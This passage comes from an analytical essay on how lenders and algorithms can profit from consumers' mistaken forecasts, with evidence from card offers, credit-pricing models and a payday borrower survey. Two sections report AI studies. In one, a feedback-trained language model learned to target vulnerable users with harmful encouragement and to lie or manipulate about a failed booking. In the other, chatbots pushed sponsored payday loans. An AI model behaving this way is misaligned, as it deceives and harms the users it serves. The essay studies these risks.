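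The $35 overdraft fee in the last section works the same way, because the waste there was the $10 of effort sophisticated customers spent avoiding it. With perfect prediction and perfect competition, sophisticated customers would get an account with no gift and no fee to avoid. Naive customers would get their own $35 back as a gift and break even, instead of losing $21. This depends on competition. A bank without rivals would keep the $35, as would banks that cannot safely pay people to open accounts. If few customers are naive and the prediction is weak, most people in both predicted groups still take precautions, and prediction can lower welfare even in these markets.

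When the waste affects only naive customers, predicting who they are does not change total welfare. For example, a car dealer offers rust-proofing and paint protection to every buyer, and naive buyers accept while sophisticated buyers decline. The dealer has no reason to withhold the offer from anyone, and so gains nothing from knowing in advance which buyers are naive.

Overdrafts could fit any of these descriptions. A customer might misjudge how often she will run short, misjudge how carefully she will watch her balance, or not know the fee exists. Heidhues and Kőszegi cite mixed evidence from a 2008 report by the UK's Office of Fair Trading. Banks told the Office that overdraft fees had little effect on people's choice of account, which suggests customers were unaware of them. But most customers who had paid the fees had heard of them beforehand. The welfare effect of better prediction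 in this market is therefore uncertain, even in theory.

The theory also doesn't consider whether people should buy the product at all. Heidhues and Kőszegi point out that a firm selling something worth less than it costs may be unable to break even on the general public. If the firm can identify naive customers, it may be able to profit by selling only to them, which keeps a harmful product on sale that would otherwise have failed. The firm may also learn from its predictions that sophisticated customers are not worth serving.

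### What US card issuers put in the post

Heidhues and Kőszegi acknowledged in 2017 that direct evidence of firms doing this was limited. Some of the best evidence comes from credit card offers sent by post. In *Do credit card companies screen for behavioural biases?*, Ru and Schoar (2020) used data from a market research firm that each month paid more than 4,000 US households to hand over every card offer they received. The full collection holds over 1.3 million offers from 1999 to 2016, but the main analysis covers 849,672 of them and stops in 2007, before the financial crisis and the Credit CARD Act.

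The researchers had scans of about three quarters of these letters and used text-recognition software to record each term's position, size and colour, and the difficulty of the surrounding language. Every cash-back and air-miles reward appeared on the front page, which they counted as including the envelope. Only about 6% of letters mentioned the late fee there, and 4% mentioned the penalty interest rate for customers who fell behind. Late fees that appeared on the front tended to be low.

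Ru and Schoar then compared the offers to different households, using education as a stand-in for financial sophistication. After they adjusted for income, age, household composition, state, card issuer and the general level of interest rates, the offers to people with graduate degrees differed from those to people who had not finished high school.

| Term | Offers to graduate-degree households |
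|---|---|
| Late fee | $0.65 lower (2%) |
| Fee for exceeding the credit limit | $1.18 lower (4%) |
| Penalty interest rate | 0.28 percentage points lower (1%) |
| Chance of a low introductory rate | 4.8 percentage points lower (11%) |
| Chance that the late fee appears on the front page | 2.6 percentage points higher |

Lenders also offered better-educated households cards with higher annual fees. This matches the overdraft example, where the sophisticated customer pays more at the start and the naive one pays more later. The letters to less-educated households used harder language on the back pages, where most of the costs were listed.

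Ru and Schoar give several reasons to doubt that low education simply indicates a shortage of money, which might lead a household to knowingly want a card that postpones its costs. Richer households were offered higher late fees, the reverse of the pattern for education. The results held when the researchers added credit scores in the CFPB's version of the data. A customer who wants to postpone her costs also has good reason to ask what they will be, so an issuer would gain little by putting them on the back page. Finally, less-educated households received more offers that were worse than another offer to similar households on all 14 terms the researchers could measure, and nobody who compared the two would choose the worse one.

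An issuer that attracts people who misjudge their costs also risks attracting people who can't pay, which limits how much it will target them. A further test looked at states that raised their maximum unemployment benefits by at least 10% in a year, which made lending to their residents safer. A firm that priced only for risk would likely have offered cheaper terms. Instead, late fees rose by about 2.7%, the share of offers with a low introductory rate rose by 12.3 percentage points, and regular interest rates did not change significantly. Late fees rose more for less-educated households.

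The study is good evidence that issuers sent different terms to different kinds of people, and that income and credit risk do not explain the difference. The gaps in fees were small, though. A customer who paid late twice would have paid $1.30 more on the typical offer to the least-educated group than on the typical offer to the most-educated one. Ru and Schoar did not observe who accepted the offers or what they paid, so the study can't show how much anyone lost. Education is also a rough guide to naivete, since many people without a high school diploma understand late fees.

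It is harder to tell what the issuers intended. Somebody chose to print the late fee on the back page, which looks like a deliberate trap. It is less clear why particular households received particular letters. Marketing staff may have aimed the most expensive terms at less-educated people, or a statistical model may have picked those households because similar ones had responded before. The letters would look the same in either case, and Ru and Schoar had no access to the issuers' models. Their main data also end in 2007, so they provide little evidence about how lenders use machine learning now.

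### Does personalisation help or harm?

Lawyers have debated the same problem across consumer markets. *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets* (Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen, 2023) compares treating all customers alike with using algorithms to tailor prices and products to each person. It concludes that tailoring is generally beneficial when customers are informed and rational, and often harmful when they are not. The book *Algorithmic Harm* (Bar-Gill and Sunstein, 2025) extends the argument and also covers workers and voters.

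An example with four customers shows how the argument works. A product costs $50 to supply and normally sells for $80. An algorithm then learns the most each customer will pay and charges her that amount.

| Customer | True value to her | Value she believes | Result at $80 | Result at a personal price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $100 | $100 | gains $20 | pays $100, gains nothing |
| Beth | $60 | $60 | does not buy | pays $60, breaks even |
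| Cara | $60 | $100 | loses $20 | pays $100, loses $40 |
| Dina | $40 | $70 | does not buy | pays $70, loses $30 |

Ana pays more, but the seller gains what she loses. Beth's purchase creates $10 of value, and she gets some of it if the algorithm slightly underestimates what she would pay. Purchases like hers are the argument for charging informed customers personal prices. Cara overpays by more than she used to. Dina gets a discount from the usual price, which leads her to buy something that costs $10 more to supply than it is worth to her. In Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024), Bar-Gill defends price differences that reflect wealth or taste, but says the harm is significantly larger when a customer pays more only because of a stronger bias.

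Bar-Gill and colleagues also argue that research on algorithmic harm has concentrated too much on race and sex. They expect algorithms will often reduce such discrimination in consumer markets, and want regulators to look also for discrimination against people who are uninformed or whose judgment is biased. They accept that exploiting mistakes can harm women and people of colour most, so the two concerns overlap.

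In a September 2025 review of two related papers for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Omri Ben-Shahar wrote that this literature ignores repeated findings that personalized prices help low-income customers. He thinks that how much a person can afford is the easiest thing for an algorithm to infer. The papers, by Haggai Porat, also suggest that customers can counter personalized pricing. In Porat's laboratory experiment, people turned down early offers in order to get lower prices later, and did so more when they knew how the algorithm worked.

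CCIA, a tech industry trade association, makes a similar case in *Personalized Pricing Is Good, Actually* (2026). It cites a field experiment by Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra in which more than 60% of a company's customers would have paid less under personalized prices than under the most profitable single price. It adds that stores can only guess what a customer will pay, and that competing sellers tend to aim discounts at each other's customers.

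These are good reasons not to ban personal pricing outright, but they are weaker for credit than for goods like groceries, where they are most convincing because people know what a box of eggs is worth to them. The naive customer in the overdraft example would count among those who pay less, because her maintenance fee falls. Competition would cut that fee further without reducing the charge she fails to foresee. Porat's strategy of holding out for a better price requires the foresight that a naive borrower lacks. Dina, too, would count in the figures as someone a discount had brought into the market.

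Another objection is to dividing customers into sophisticated and unsophisticated. A review of the book, CEME's *‘Algorithmic Harm’ by Oren Bar-Gill and Cass Sunstein*, argues that people can be well informed about one product and badly informed about another, and that emergencies and sudden changes in income also affect what they will pay. The book uses the labels to describe how likely a mistake is, not fixed types of people, which partly answers this objection. The point about emergencies matters more for lending, because an algorithm may identify a borrower who will pay a high price without showing whether she has misjudged the loan or urgently needs the money.

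In January, Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026) replied to comments on the book in a short article also titled *Algorithmic Harm*. They restated their view that unsophisticated consumers are especially vulnerable, and discussed some benefits of personalisation, the drawbacks of forbidding it and the practical difficulties with their own proposals. They also considered whether an algorithm might be said to have an unconscious. In lending, the practical question is whether a model can come to target people's mistakes without being given a definition of a mistake.

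## How could a model learn to exploit mistakes when nobody asks it to?

A model can learn to exploit mistakes if the profit figures in its training records include money that customers lost by misjudging themselves. Its objective must count the resulting fees as a success, and the records must include some trait that is more common among the people who pay them. The model can learn this without a definition of a mistake or any data on what customers expected.

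### A toy lender

A hypothetical lender has two ways of lending $100. Offer A is an instalment loan repaid over twelve weeks, with a fixed charge of $30. Offer B is the same payday loan as before, with a $15 fee every two weeks. Someone who repays Offer B on the first due date pays $15 in fees, while a naive borrower, who renews five times, pays $90. Some naive borrowers eventually default, which costs the lender an average of $20 per naive borrower, so it earns $70 from each on average. Everyone repays Offer A, so the lender earns $30 from each borrower who gets it. Each applicant sees one offer and accepts it.

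For a year, the lender assigns the two offers at random and records its profit on each customer. It also has their bank records. Of the applicants whose balance stays steady before payday, 20% are naive about reborrowing, compared with 70% of those whose balance often runs low. The lender does not know these percentages, and its data include no variable for naivety. Its developers fit a model that predicts profit from the balance history and the offer, then give each new applicant the offer with the higher predicted profit.

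| | Steady balance (20% naive) | Low balance (70% naive) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on Offer A | $30 | $30 |
| Profit on Offer B | $26 | $53.50 |
| Default losses on Offer B (already deducted) | $4 | $14 |
| Offer the model picks | A | B |

The $53.50 is 0.3 × $15 plus 0.7 × $70. In general, B earns 15 + 55p dollars when a share p of the group is naive, so the model switches from A to B once p passes about 27%.

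Most borrowers end up with the wrong loan. Loan A costs $30 whether the borrower repays in two weeks or twelve, while loan B costs $15 for two weeks and $90 for twelve, so B is better only for those who repay quickly. The model gives A to the group that mostly repays quickly and B to the group that mostly doesn't.

The new data then appear to confirm the choice. Low-balance customers bring in an average of $53.50, as predicted, so a manager who checks the model's accuracy will find nothing wrong. The renewal fees may also drain some customers' accounts before payday, which would move those customers from the steady group into the group that gets B.

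The model optimizes for renewals, and it exploits borrowers' mistakes only to the extent that those mistakes lead to renewals. Under the correct-forecast test, a naive borrower who foresaw her renewals would take Offer A if she could get it, and the lender would lose the extra $23.50 it earns per low-balance customer.

Real lenders have many variables that could serve the same purpose as the bank balance. At the Indiana payday lender, even the date of a customer's first loan would help identify borrowers likely to make mistakes, because newer customers made larger forecasting errors. But a model that selects customers for fee income might instead pick regular customers who renew often and expect to.

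### Default, clicks and lifetime value

A model that predicts only default would flag the toy lender's low-balance group as risky, because expected losses on Offer B are $14 per customer in that group and $4 in the steady group. The lender might then refuse those applicants or lend them less. In this example, the errors that raise a customer's predicted profit also raise their predicted risk of default, because they lead to more renewals and more renewals lead to more losses. A default model doesn't always protect borrowers, since the lender may respond to the higher risk by raising the price.

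Suppose the advertisements show a $30 charge for A and a $15 fee for B. Naive and sophisticated borrowers both expect to pay $15 for B, so both will tend to click on it. A recommender that maximises clicks would therefore show B to everyone and learn nothing about who is naive. Commissions, however, can still depend on borrowers' mistakes. If the lender behind B uses its renewal income to pay a higher commission, a recommender that maximises commission will favour B even though it has no data on renewals.

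Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan studied a more general version of this problem in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). They modelled a media platform that wants to make its users happy but can observe only how much they use it. Users have an impulsive side and a side that considers long-run value, and either can produce a long session. The platform can therefore increase use while making people worse off, without intending to.

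Lifetime value, the total profit a firm expects from a customer over the whole relationship, can push a model toward exploiting mistakes or away from it. It includes profit from every renewal, which a measure of profit on a single loan would miss, but it also accounts for the income a lender loses when an unhappy customer leaves.

### Finding the same answer by trial

A firm can reach the same result without a predictive model. In an A/B test, it gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen customers and keeps the version that scores better. Suppose the toy lender's two groups are the same size, so that 45% of all its applicants are naive. In a test on the whole population, B would earn $39.75 and A $30, so the lender would switch everyone to B. B would win only because of the naive borrowers' renewals, even though the lender had not singled anyone out.

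Testing each group separately raises average profit slightly further, to $41.75, because steady customers go back to A. A small test can be enough. If 100 low-balance customers receive B, the average profit from them will typically be within about $2.50 of the true $53.50, far above the $30 from A. For steady customers, the gap between the offers is only $4, which random variation could easily hide in a sample that small.

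A bandit algorithm runs this kind of test continuously. It gives most customers the offer that is currently ahead, tries the others occasionally, and shifts towards whatever earns more. *Bandit Profit-maximization for Targeted Marketing* (2024) works out such algorithms for a firm that divides its customers into types. In one version the firm gives each type a promotional credit, c, and charges everyone a price, p. Its expected profit from a type is

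r × (p × d − c)

where r is the number of people of that type who try the service and d is the demand that follows. The algorithm learns d by trying different credits and prices. The paper concerns marketing in general and does not discuss loans or mistakes. But demand from people who forget to cancel a trial would enter d just as demand from satisfied customers does, and the algorithm would spend more on types with plenty of either.

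### How published credit models count profit

Banks were automating such decisions well before the current generation of AI. *Managing Credit Lines and Prices for Bank One Credit Cards* (Trench, Pederson and colleagues, 2003) describes PORTICO, a system that chose an interest rate and credit limit for each cardholder. It used each account's history of purchases, payments, profitability and delinquency risk to maximize the net present value of the whole portfolio, meaning all future profit discounted to today. In tests lasting more than a year, it outperformed the bank's existing method, and the team estimated that it could add more than $75 million to annual profit. Net present value can include any interest or fee a customer pays, whatever the reason.

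More recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns which actions bring the most numerical reward over time. The designers have to write that reward down, which shows what counts as success.

Khraishi and Okhrati (2022), in *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit*, applied the method to instalment loans. Khraishi worked at NatWest, a British bank, as well as University College London. For each application the agent picks an interest rate, and its reward is

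P(accept) × [(1 − PD) × (total payments − capital cost) − PD × LGD × capital cost]

PD is the probability of default, and LGD is the share of the money the lender loses if the borrower defaults, which the paper sets at 50%. Capital cost is the total cost of the same loan at the prime rate, a benchmark for lenders' own borrowing costs. The formula counts interest as part of total payments. It leaves out late fees, although the paper notes that the agent could also be allowed to set product fees.

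Suppose a loan has a capital cost of $10,500, total payments of $11,500 and a 4% chance of default. The loan is worth $750 to the lender if the applicant accepts it. If she has a 40% chance of accepting, the offer is worth $300 on average. A higher rate raises total payments to $12,000 and the value of an accepted loan to $1,230. The higher rate gives a better reward as long as her chance of accepting stays above about 24%. The agent therefore learns to charge more to people who are less likely to decline.

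Khraishi and Okhrati give the example of someone who has just lost a job and may accept an uncompetitive rate for fear of not getting another offer. The lender's data would not show the reason. They raise this as a problem for the lender, because the borrower is riskier than she looks. A borrower who accepts because she has misread the rate would look the same to the agent. The paper also warns lenders to make sure that added variables, such as income, do not lead to unfair prices.

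Credit limits have a more direct connection to reborrowing. *AI Powered Credit Limit Decisions for Revolving Credit* (2025) describes an agent developed at Advanzia Bank, a card issuer based in Luxembourg. The agent has ten possible actions, which range from leaving a customer's limit alone to raising it by 40%. Its reward is revenue minus losses, where

revenue = limit × share used × (1 − PD) × APR

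loss = limit × share used × PD × (1 − recovery rate)

Suppose a customer uses half of her €2,000 limit at a 20% APR, with a 5% chance of default and a 40% recovery rate. The bank's expected annual revenue is €190 and its expected loss is €30, so the reward is €160. If the limit rises by 40% and she still uses half of it, the reward rises to €224. At these rates, a higher limit increases the reward as long as her chance of default is below 25%.

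The formula has no term for late fees, but it still counts income from borrowers' mistakes, because it includes in full the kind of unexpected interest that naive borrowers pay in Heidhues and Kőszegi's model of credit. The agent's inputs are each customer's default probability, revenue, loss, current limit and trend, none of which distinguishes a planned balance from an unplanned one.

In *Optimizing Credit Limit Adjustments Under Adversarial Goals Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Alfonso-Sánchez, Solano and colleagues, a team that included researchers at the Colombian technology company Rappi, trained an agent to adjust card limits. A related paper, *Optimizing Credit Limit Adjustments Under Adversarial Goals Using Causal Learning* (2024), estimates how each person would respond to a higher limit compared with no change. Individual estimates predict profit better than average behaviour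 does, because some people ignore a new limit and others borrow up to it. People with strong present focus are likely to be among those who borrow more.

*Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (2022) uses a similar reward for approving a loan, the interest earned minus the capital lost in defaults. These rewards are all sensible measures of a lender's income. A model trained on them could learn to exploit customers' mistakes, but showing that one did would require comparing what customers expected to pay with what they later paid.

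### Experiments in which systems learned to exploit people

The clearest evidence that a machine can find human weaknesses from behaviour alone comes from laboratory games. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used records of people playing a game normally to train a neural network to imitate their choices. They then trained a second program, the adversary, against this imitation and had it play against new people.

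In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares, and the adversary's goal was to make them prefer one of them, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't reward the target more often. It learned to place the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square, so players didn't see most of them. The 157 human players chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

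A second game is closer to lending, because the program's objective involved only money. A human investor received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could send any part of them to a trustee, played by the program. The amount sent tripled, and the trustee chose how much to return. The researchers trained one version to earn as much as possible and another to equalise the two players' total earnings. The profit-seeking version repaid generously early on, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The fair version repaid more, and investors sent more as the game went on.

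Nobody told the first version to win people's trust and then abuse it. Both versions learned from the same records by the same method, so the difference came from the objective. The stakes were only one cent per unit, however, and the investors could not switch to another trustee or complain to a regulator. The experiment shows that a model can learn such strategies from modest amounts of data, but a lender faces more constraints than the trustee did.

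Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a language model could also learn to single out a small vulnerable group. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to earn positive ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful behaviour such as drug use. Most rated responsible advice highly, but a "gameable" minority gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the behaviour. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful behaviour, while still giving everyone else responsible advice.

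The descriptions of gameable users originally hinted that these users were gullible, which made them easier to identify. The targeting persisted when the researchers removed that hint, so the model could use other differences between the groups, as the toy lender's model used bank balances.

The safeguards worked only partly. Mixing standard safety examples into training, up to 75% of the data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. The researchers also used another model to filter out harmful conversations. In a setting where the chatbot's ticket-booking tool failed, filtering stopped it from lying that the booking had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to target 2% of users.

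The users in this study were language models instructed to reward bad advice, so the results can't show how many real people would do the same. The rewards also came within a conversation or two. When the researchers tried to train over as many as ten steps, the process became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. Reborrowing earns the lender fees over weeks or months, but the lender can avoid training over many steps by adding up a customer's fees afterwards and using the total as a single training label.

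### Chatbots with a payday lender as sponsor

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a user with serious money troubles who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot's instructions named payday lenders as sponsors and encouraged it to promote them when necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models recommended the loans at least 60% of the time, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 Next reached 100% when they answered with little or no reasoning. The tenth, Claude 4.5 Opus, recommended them in 0% to 1% of trials, so a model could decline under the same instructions.

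*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models, including ten with openly available weights. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted promotions with a keyword search, so a reply that warned against payday loans would also have counted. They checked 30 replies and put this error below 2%, but a sample of 30 can't rule out an error rate of up to about 10%, which would still leave the promotion rate very high.

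These chatbots were following a prompt, and nobody had trained them on loan revenue. Other results suggest that they weren't optimising for the sponsor's income. In a related test, a travel chatbot could recommend a sponsored flight or a much cheaper one. Maier and colleagues found that raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5's recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased sponsored recommendations by about 80 points. Wu and colleagues also found that models recommended the sponsored flight more often to better-off users, at 64% against 49% for poorer users, and most models showed this pattern.

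The loan tests therefore show that the models weakly resist a harmful instruction, which is closer to a designed trap than to learned exploitation. But a company that trained its chatbot to earn commissions would be starting from a model that already recommends payday loans readily. Wu and colleagues mention training through rewards as another way to make chatbots promote sponsors, but did not test it. A test would need to combine their loan scenario with the kind of training that Williams and colleagues used, and check whether the chatbot came to recommend loans more often to users who misjudge what they will repay.

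### Why it might not happen

Default losses are the most obvious restraint. In the toy example, default costs would have to rise from $20 to about $54 per naive borrower before B stopped being the better choice for the low-balance group. A lender with larger loans or no access to the borrower's bank account could easily exceed that amount. Advanzia also keeps its agent's choices within existing loss thresholds, according to *AI Powered Credit Limit Decisions for Revolving Credit*. This protects customers from credit limits that are likely to end in default, but it does much less for a customer who pays interest for years without defaulting, since she is profitable and looks safe.

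The model also can't target naive borrowers with B unless the lender links each person's renewals over time, which a lender with a customer database can readily do. If the toy lender treats every renewal as a separate loan, B earns at most $15 per loan and A earns $30, so the model picks A for everyone. If the lender counts only income from the first two weeks, A has earned about $5 and B $15, so the model picks B for everyone.

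Past decisions also limit what a model can learn. Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues' historical data allowed only two possible actions per customer. Khraishi and Okhrati note that lenders have rarely varied their prices much and may forbid live experiments, because an agent that learns by trial and error could set some very costly prices. They use a method that lowers the estimated value of actions unlike those in the records, which keeps the agent close to the lender's past behaviour. The agent is therefore less likely to discover a new way of exploiting customers, but it would readily continue one that staff had already tried.

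Customers who feel cheated may leave. Suppose borrowers who received Offer A come back for a second loan and naive borrowers who received B never do. A then earns $60 per customer, while B earns at most $58 per customer in the low-balance group, even if everyone who repaid it promptly also returns. The model therefore switches to A, but only if its objective includes earnings from the second loan. The example also assumes that borrowers blame the lender, but someone who renewed five times may blame a bad few months instead. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about chatbots, whose owners have to weigh advertising income against the risk of driving users away.

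Complaints affect the model's training in the same way as losses if the firm includes a cost for them in the model's objective. Otherwise they go to a different department and have no effect on training. A complaints team may still notice the pattern and have the model withdrawn, but borrowers who blame themselves for renewing have little reason to complain.

Some compliance rules would work better than others. A lender might delete bank balances from the model because they seem too sensitive. In the toy example this would make things worse, because the lender could then only compare the offers across all applicants, and B is more profitable overall. The steady group's naive borrowers, who had been getting A, would now get B as well. Limiting the product itself would work better. If borrowers could take Offer B for at most three terms in a row, a naive borrower would pay $45 in fees, or $25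 after the same losses. B would then earn $22 from the low-balance group, and the model would choose A for everyone, so nobody would need to identify the naive borrowers.

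## How well do payday borrowers foresee their own borrowing?

The toy lender in the last section profited because many of its customers did not foresee their renewals. Real payday customers also renew often, but the best available study suggests that most regular borrowers know they will. Newer customers predict their renewals much less accurately.

### The pattern that worried regulators

The CFPB's *Payday Loans and Deposit Advance Products* (2013) examined more than 15 million loans made by payday shops over a year. The median borrower took 10 loans in the year and paid $458 in fees, according to the *Prepared Remarks of Richard Cordray on the PaydayDAP Study Press Call*. Half of the borrowers were in debt for at least 199 days of the year.

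Burke, Lanning and colleagues (2014), in *CFPB Data Point*, tracked repeat borrowing across more than 12 million loans in 30 states. Customers reborrowed within 14 days after 82% of loans. In states that required a wait between loans, usually one day, far fewer people renewed on the same day, but the 14-day rate was within three percentage points of the rate elsewhere.

These figures look different if one counts borrowers instead of loans. Suppose eight people take one loan each and two people take 16 in a row. Another loan follows 30 of the 40 loans, or 75%, although eight of the ten borrowers never renew. Burke and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. In their data, 36% of new loan sequences ended when the borrower repaid the first loan, while the 15% that reached ten or more loans contained half of all loans. The 22% of sequences with seven or more loans contained 62% of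 all loans, so they probably brought in a similar share of the fees.

The choice of sample matters for the same reason. The 2013 study followed people who had a loan in the first month of the data, many of whom were already in a long sequence. Burke and colleagues found a median of 11 loans in a year using that method. Among people who had not borrowed from the same lender in the previous month, the median was six in 11 months.

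### Why long sequences do not prove a mistake

A record of ten payday loans does not show how many the borrower expected to take. In its announcement of the 2013 study, the CFPB called many of these loans debt traps, but wrote that it was "unclear" whether borrowers fully appreciated the risk of using them for a long time.

Skiba and Tobacman tried to infer naivety from the timing of default. A borrower who foresaw that she would default should do so early to avoid the fees, so paying fees for a long time and then defaulting suggests that she didn't foresee it. As Allcott and colleagues explain, Heidhues and Strack later showed that we can't infer naivety from timing alone, because any pattern of repayment dates could also come from borrowers with no self-control problem who face a particular mix of good and bad luck. A waiter whose pay is usually low but occasionally very high might sensibly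 renew the loan until a good week comes, and default if none does.

Loan sizes don't show whether borrowers misjudged their own borrowing either. Burke and colleagues found that in more than 80% of sequences with at least two loans, the last loan was at least as large as the first. These borrowers were not gradually paying off the debt, but some may never have planned to. To find out whether they were mistaken, researchers had to ask them what they expected and compare their answers with their later borrowing.

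### The Indiana survey

Allcott and colleagues surveyed customers at 41 shops of a large payday lender in Indiana from January to March 2019. Customers who had just borrowed, or were about to, estimated their chance of taking another payday loan from any lender in the next eight weeks. The researchers compared the answers with borrowing records in a state database to which all payday lenders must report. Of the 13,191 people who borrowed on survey days, 2,122 completed the survey, and 1,205 of them passed checks for attention and consistency. Their average loan was $373 and their average income about $34,000, similar to those of the lender's other customers.

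On average, borrowers gave themselves a 70% chance of borrowing again. In the control group, which received no reward for staying out of debt, 74% borrowed again. But the size of the error depended heavily on experience. In the table, β/β̃ equals 1 for a borrower who correctly foresees her present focus.

| Borrowers | Underestimate of the chance of reborrowing | Estimated β/β̃ |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 4 points | 0.95 to 0.98 |
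| Three or fewer loans in the past six months (about a quarter) | 20 points | 0.79 to 0.89 |
| Four or more loans in the past six months | close to 0 | about 1.00 |

Before releasing these results, the researchers asked 103 experts to guess them. Most were academic economists, and the rest included state regulators, congressional staff and think-tank specialists. The researchers told them that about 70% of borrowers would borrow again, and on average the experts guessed that borrowers would predict 40%. They therefore expected borrowers to underestimate by 30 points, which is more than even the newest customers did.

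Experienced payday borrowers may predict their borrowing more accurately because they have learned from earlier loans, which give quick and expensive feedback. This fits an experiment by Bertrand and Morse in which giving borrowers information about fees and repeat borrowing reduced their borrowing. But Allcott and colleagues compared different people at one time and did not follow the same people over time. The difference could also arise if some borrowers who misjudged their first loans stopped borrowing, leaving a more accurate group.

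The survey also asked only whether a customer would borrow again, not how many times. Someone who expected one more loan and took three would count as having predicted correctly. So the results don't give the unexpected-fee share, and they may understate the error of a borrower like the one in the opening example, who pays for five renewals.

Like the sample in the CFPB's 2013 study, this one overrepresents people who borrow constantly, because they were more likely to be in a shop during the survey. That weighting is reasonable for studying where a lender's fees come from, but it is poor for counting how many people make a mistake, because it underrepresents those who borrow once or twice a year. The average error across everyone who takes a payday loan in a year could well be larger than 4 points.

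An earlier survey also found that borrowers predicted their borrowing fairly accurately. In *Assessing the Optimism of Payday Loan Borrowers* (2013), Mann asked people how long it would be before they went a whole pay period without a loan, and 60% were right to within three days. Allcott and colleagues point out that Mann included only people who had not borrowed in the past 30 days, which excludes anyone in the middle of a long sequence of loans, where most of the fees arise. Mann also did not formally test whether the errors leaned in one direction, so the other 40% could have been evenly split between too optimistic and too pessimistic, or nearly all too optimistic.

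### A $100 reward for staying out of debt

Borrowers who accurately predict their own borrowing may still wish they borrowed less. To measure this, the Indiana researchers asked each customer to choose between various sums of guaranteed money and a $100 reward for taking no payday loan for eight weeks. A small random group received what they had chosen.

Customers expected the $100 reward for staying out of debt to cut their chance of reborrowing from 70% to 50%. The reward would be worth about $40 to a customer with no self-control problem and no dislike of risk. She would have a 30% chance of staying out of debt anyway, which accounts for $30 of that value. There is another 20% chance that the reward changes her decision. In that case she collects $100 but gives up a loan that was worth between $0 and $100 to her, so she gains about $50 on average, which adds $10.

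Customers valued the reward at $52. The extra $12 suggests that they wanted the push to avoid borrowing, and it probably understates how much they wanted it, because these customers disliked risk and valued a coin flip for $100 at only $42. When asked directly, 54% said they would "very much" like extra motivation to avoid payday debt, and only 10% wanted none.

These answers are enough for a rough version of the paper's estimates. If $100 reduces expected borrowing by 20 points, the 4-point forecasting error is equivalent to $20. The average loan comes to about $426 with Indiana's maximum fee. When the due date arrives, a future debt of $426 therefore weighs on the borrower only as much as she had expected a debt of $406 to weigh, so

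β/β̃ = 406 / 426 ≈ 0.95

The $12 gives β̃. Borrowers expected the reward to prevent 0.2 renewals each, with about $476 at stake in each one (the $426 debt plus half of the reward). The share of a future cost that they expected to ignore when tempted was therefore

1 − β̃ = 12 / (0.2 × 476) ≈ 0.13

This makes β̃ about 0.87 and β about 0.83. Allowing for dislike of risk lowers the estimate of β to as little as 0.74.

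The customers far overestimated the reward's effect. It reduced borrowing by about 4 points, not the 20 they predicted, and recipients claimed only 44% of the $100 gift cards, compared with 76% of the $10 cards that everyone received for taking part. Experienced borrowers also overestimated the effect. Allcott and colleagues conclude that experience helps people predict their behaviour only in familiar conditions. If so, a regular payday customer might again mispredict her borrowing when she switches to an unfamiliar product, such as an app-based advance.

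### How much of the lender's income depends on the mistake?

The paper also simulates borrowers with different beliefs, using a 15% fee and the lender's records from 2017. These simulations allow a rough version of the correct-forecast test. All four borrowers below have a β of 0.74 and differ only in how well they foresee it.

| Simulated borrower | Average loan | Average amount repaid | Difference |
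|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees her behaviour correctly (β̃ = 0.74) | $391 | $592 | $201 |
| Average borrower (β̃ = 0.77) | $394 | $610 | $216 |
| New borrower who later learns (β̃ starts at 0.88) | $400 | $686 | $286 |
| Borrower who never learns (β̃ = 1) | $403 | $724 | $321 |

If the average borrower correctly foresaw her own behaviour, the lender's income from her, not counting repayment of the loan itself, would fall from $216 to $201, so her mistakes account for about 7% of that income. The share is 30% for a new borrower and 37% for one who never learns.

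A borrower with no present focus would pay $85 above the loan. The accurate borrower pays $116 more than that because of a self-control problem she knows about, and the correct-forecast test does not count this extra amount.

### What a model could learn from loan history

A small average error can hide a group of borrowers with a large one. If a quarter of borrowers underestimate their reborrowing by 20 points and everyone else is right, the average error is 5 points, close to the 4 points in the Indiana survey. That average would raise little concern, but a model that could identify that quarter would have found the borrowers most likely to be wrong.

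A lender would not need much data to identify the borrowers who underestimate their future borrowing. Each additional loan in the past six months was associated with 2.7 points less underestimation, even after the researchers adjusted for the other information in the lender's records. Income and the lender's internal credit score had no detectable relationship with the error. Loan history is an imperfect guide, though, since many new customers predict well and some regular ones don't.

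Experienced borrowers were more accurate than new ones mainly because they predicted more borrowing, not because they borrowed less. The two groups therefore renew at more similar rates than their forecasts suggest, and a model that selected customers by fee income alone would have little basis for singling out new ones.

The difference in their forecasts matters more when customers can turn an offer down. The toy lender's applicants accepted every offer, but suppose they could refuse a loan that was cheap for two weeks and expensive after that. A regular customer who expects to renew would often decline, while a new customer who expects to repay on time would accept and then renew anyway. A model trained on both acceptance and later fees could learn to send that offer to people with short loan histories. The Indiana lender charged everyone the legal maximum, so the study can't show whether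 this happens.

### Bans and limits on repeat loans

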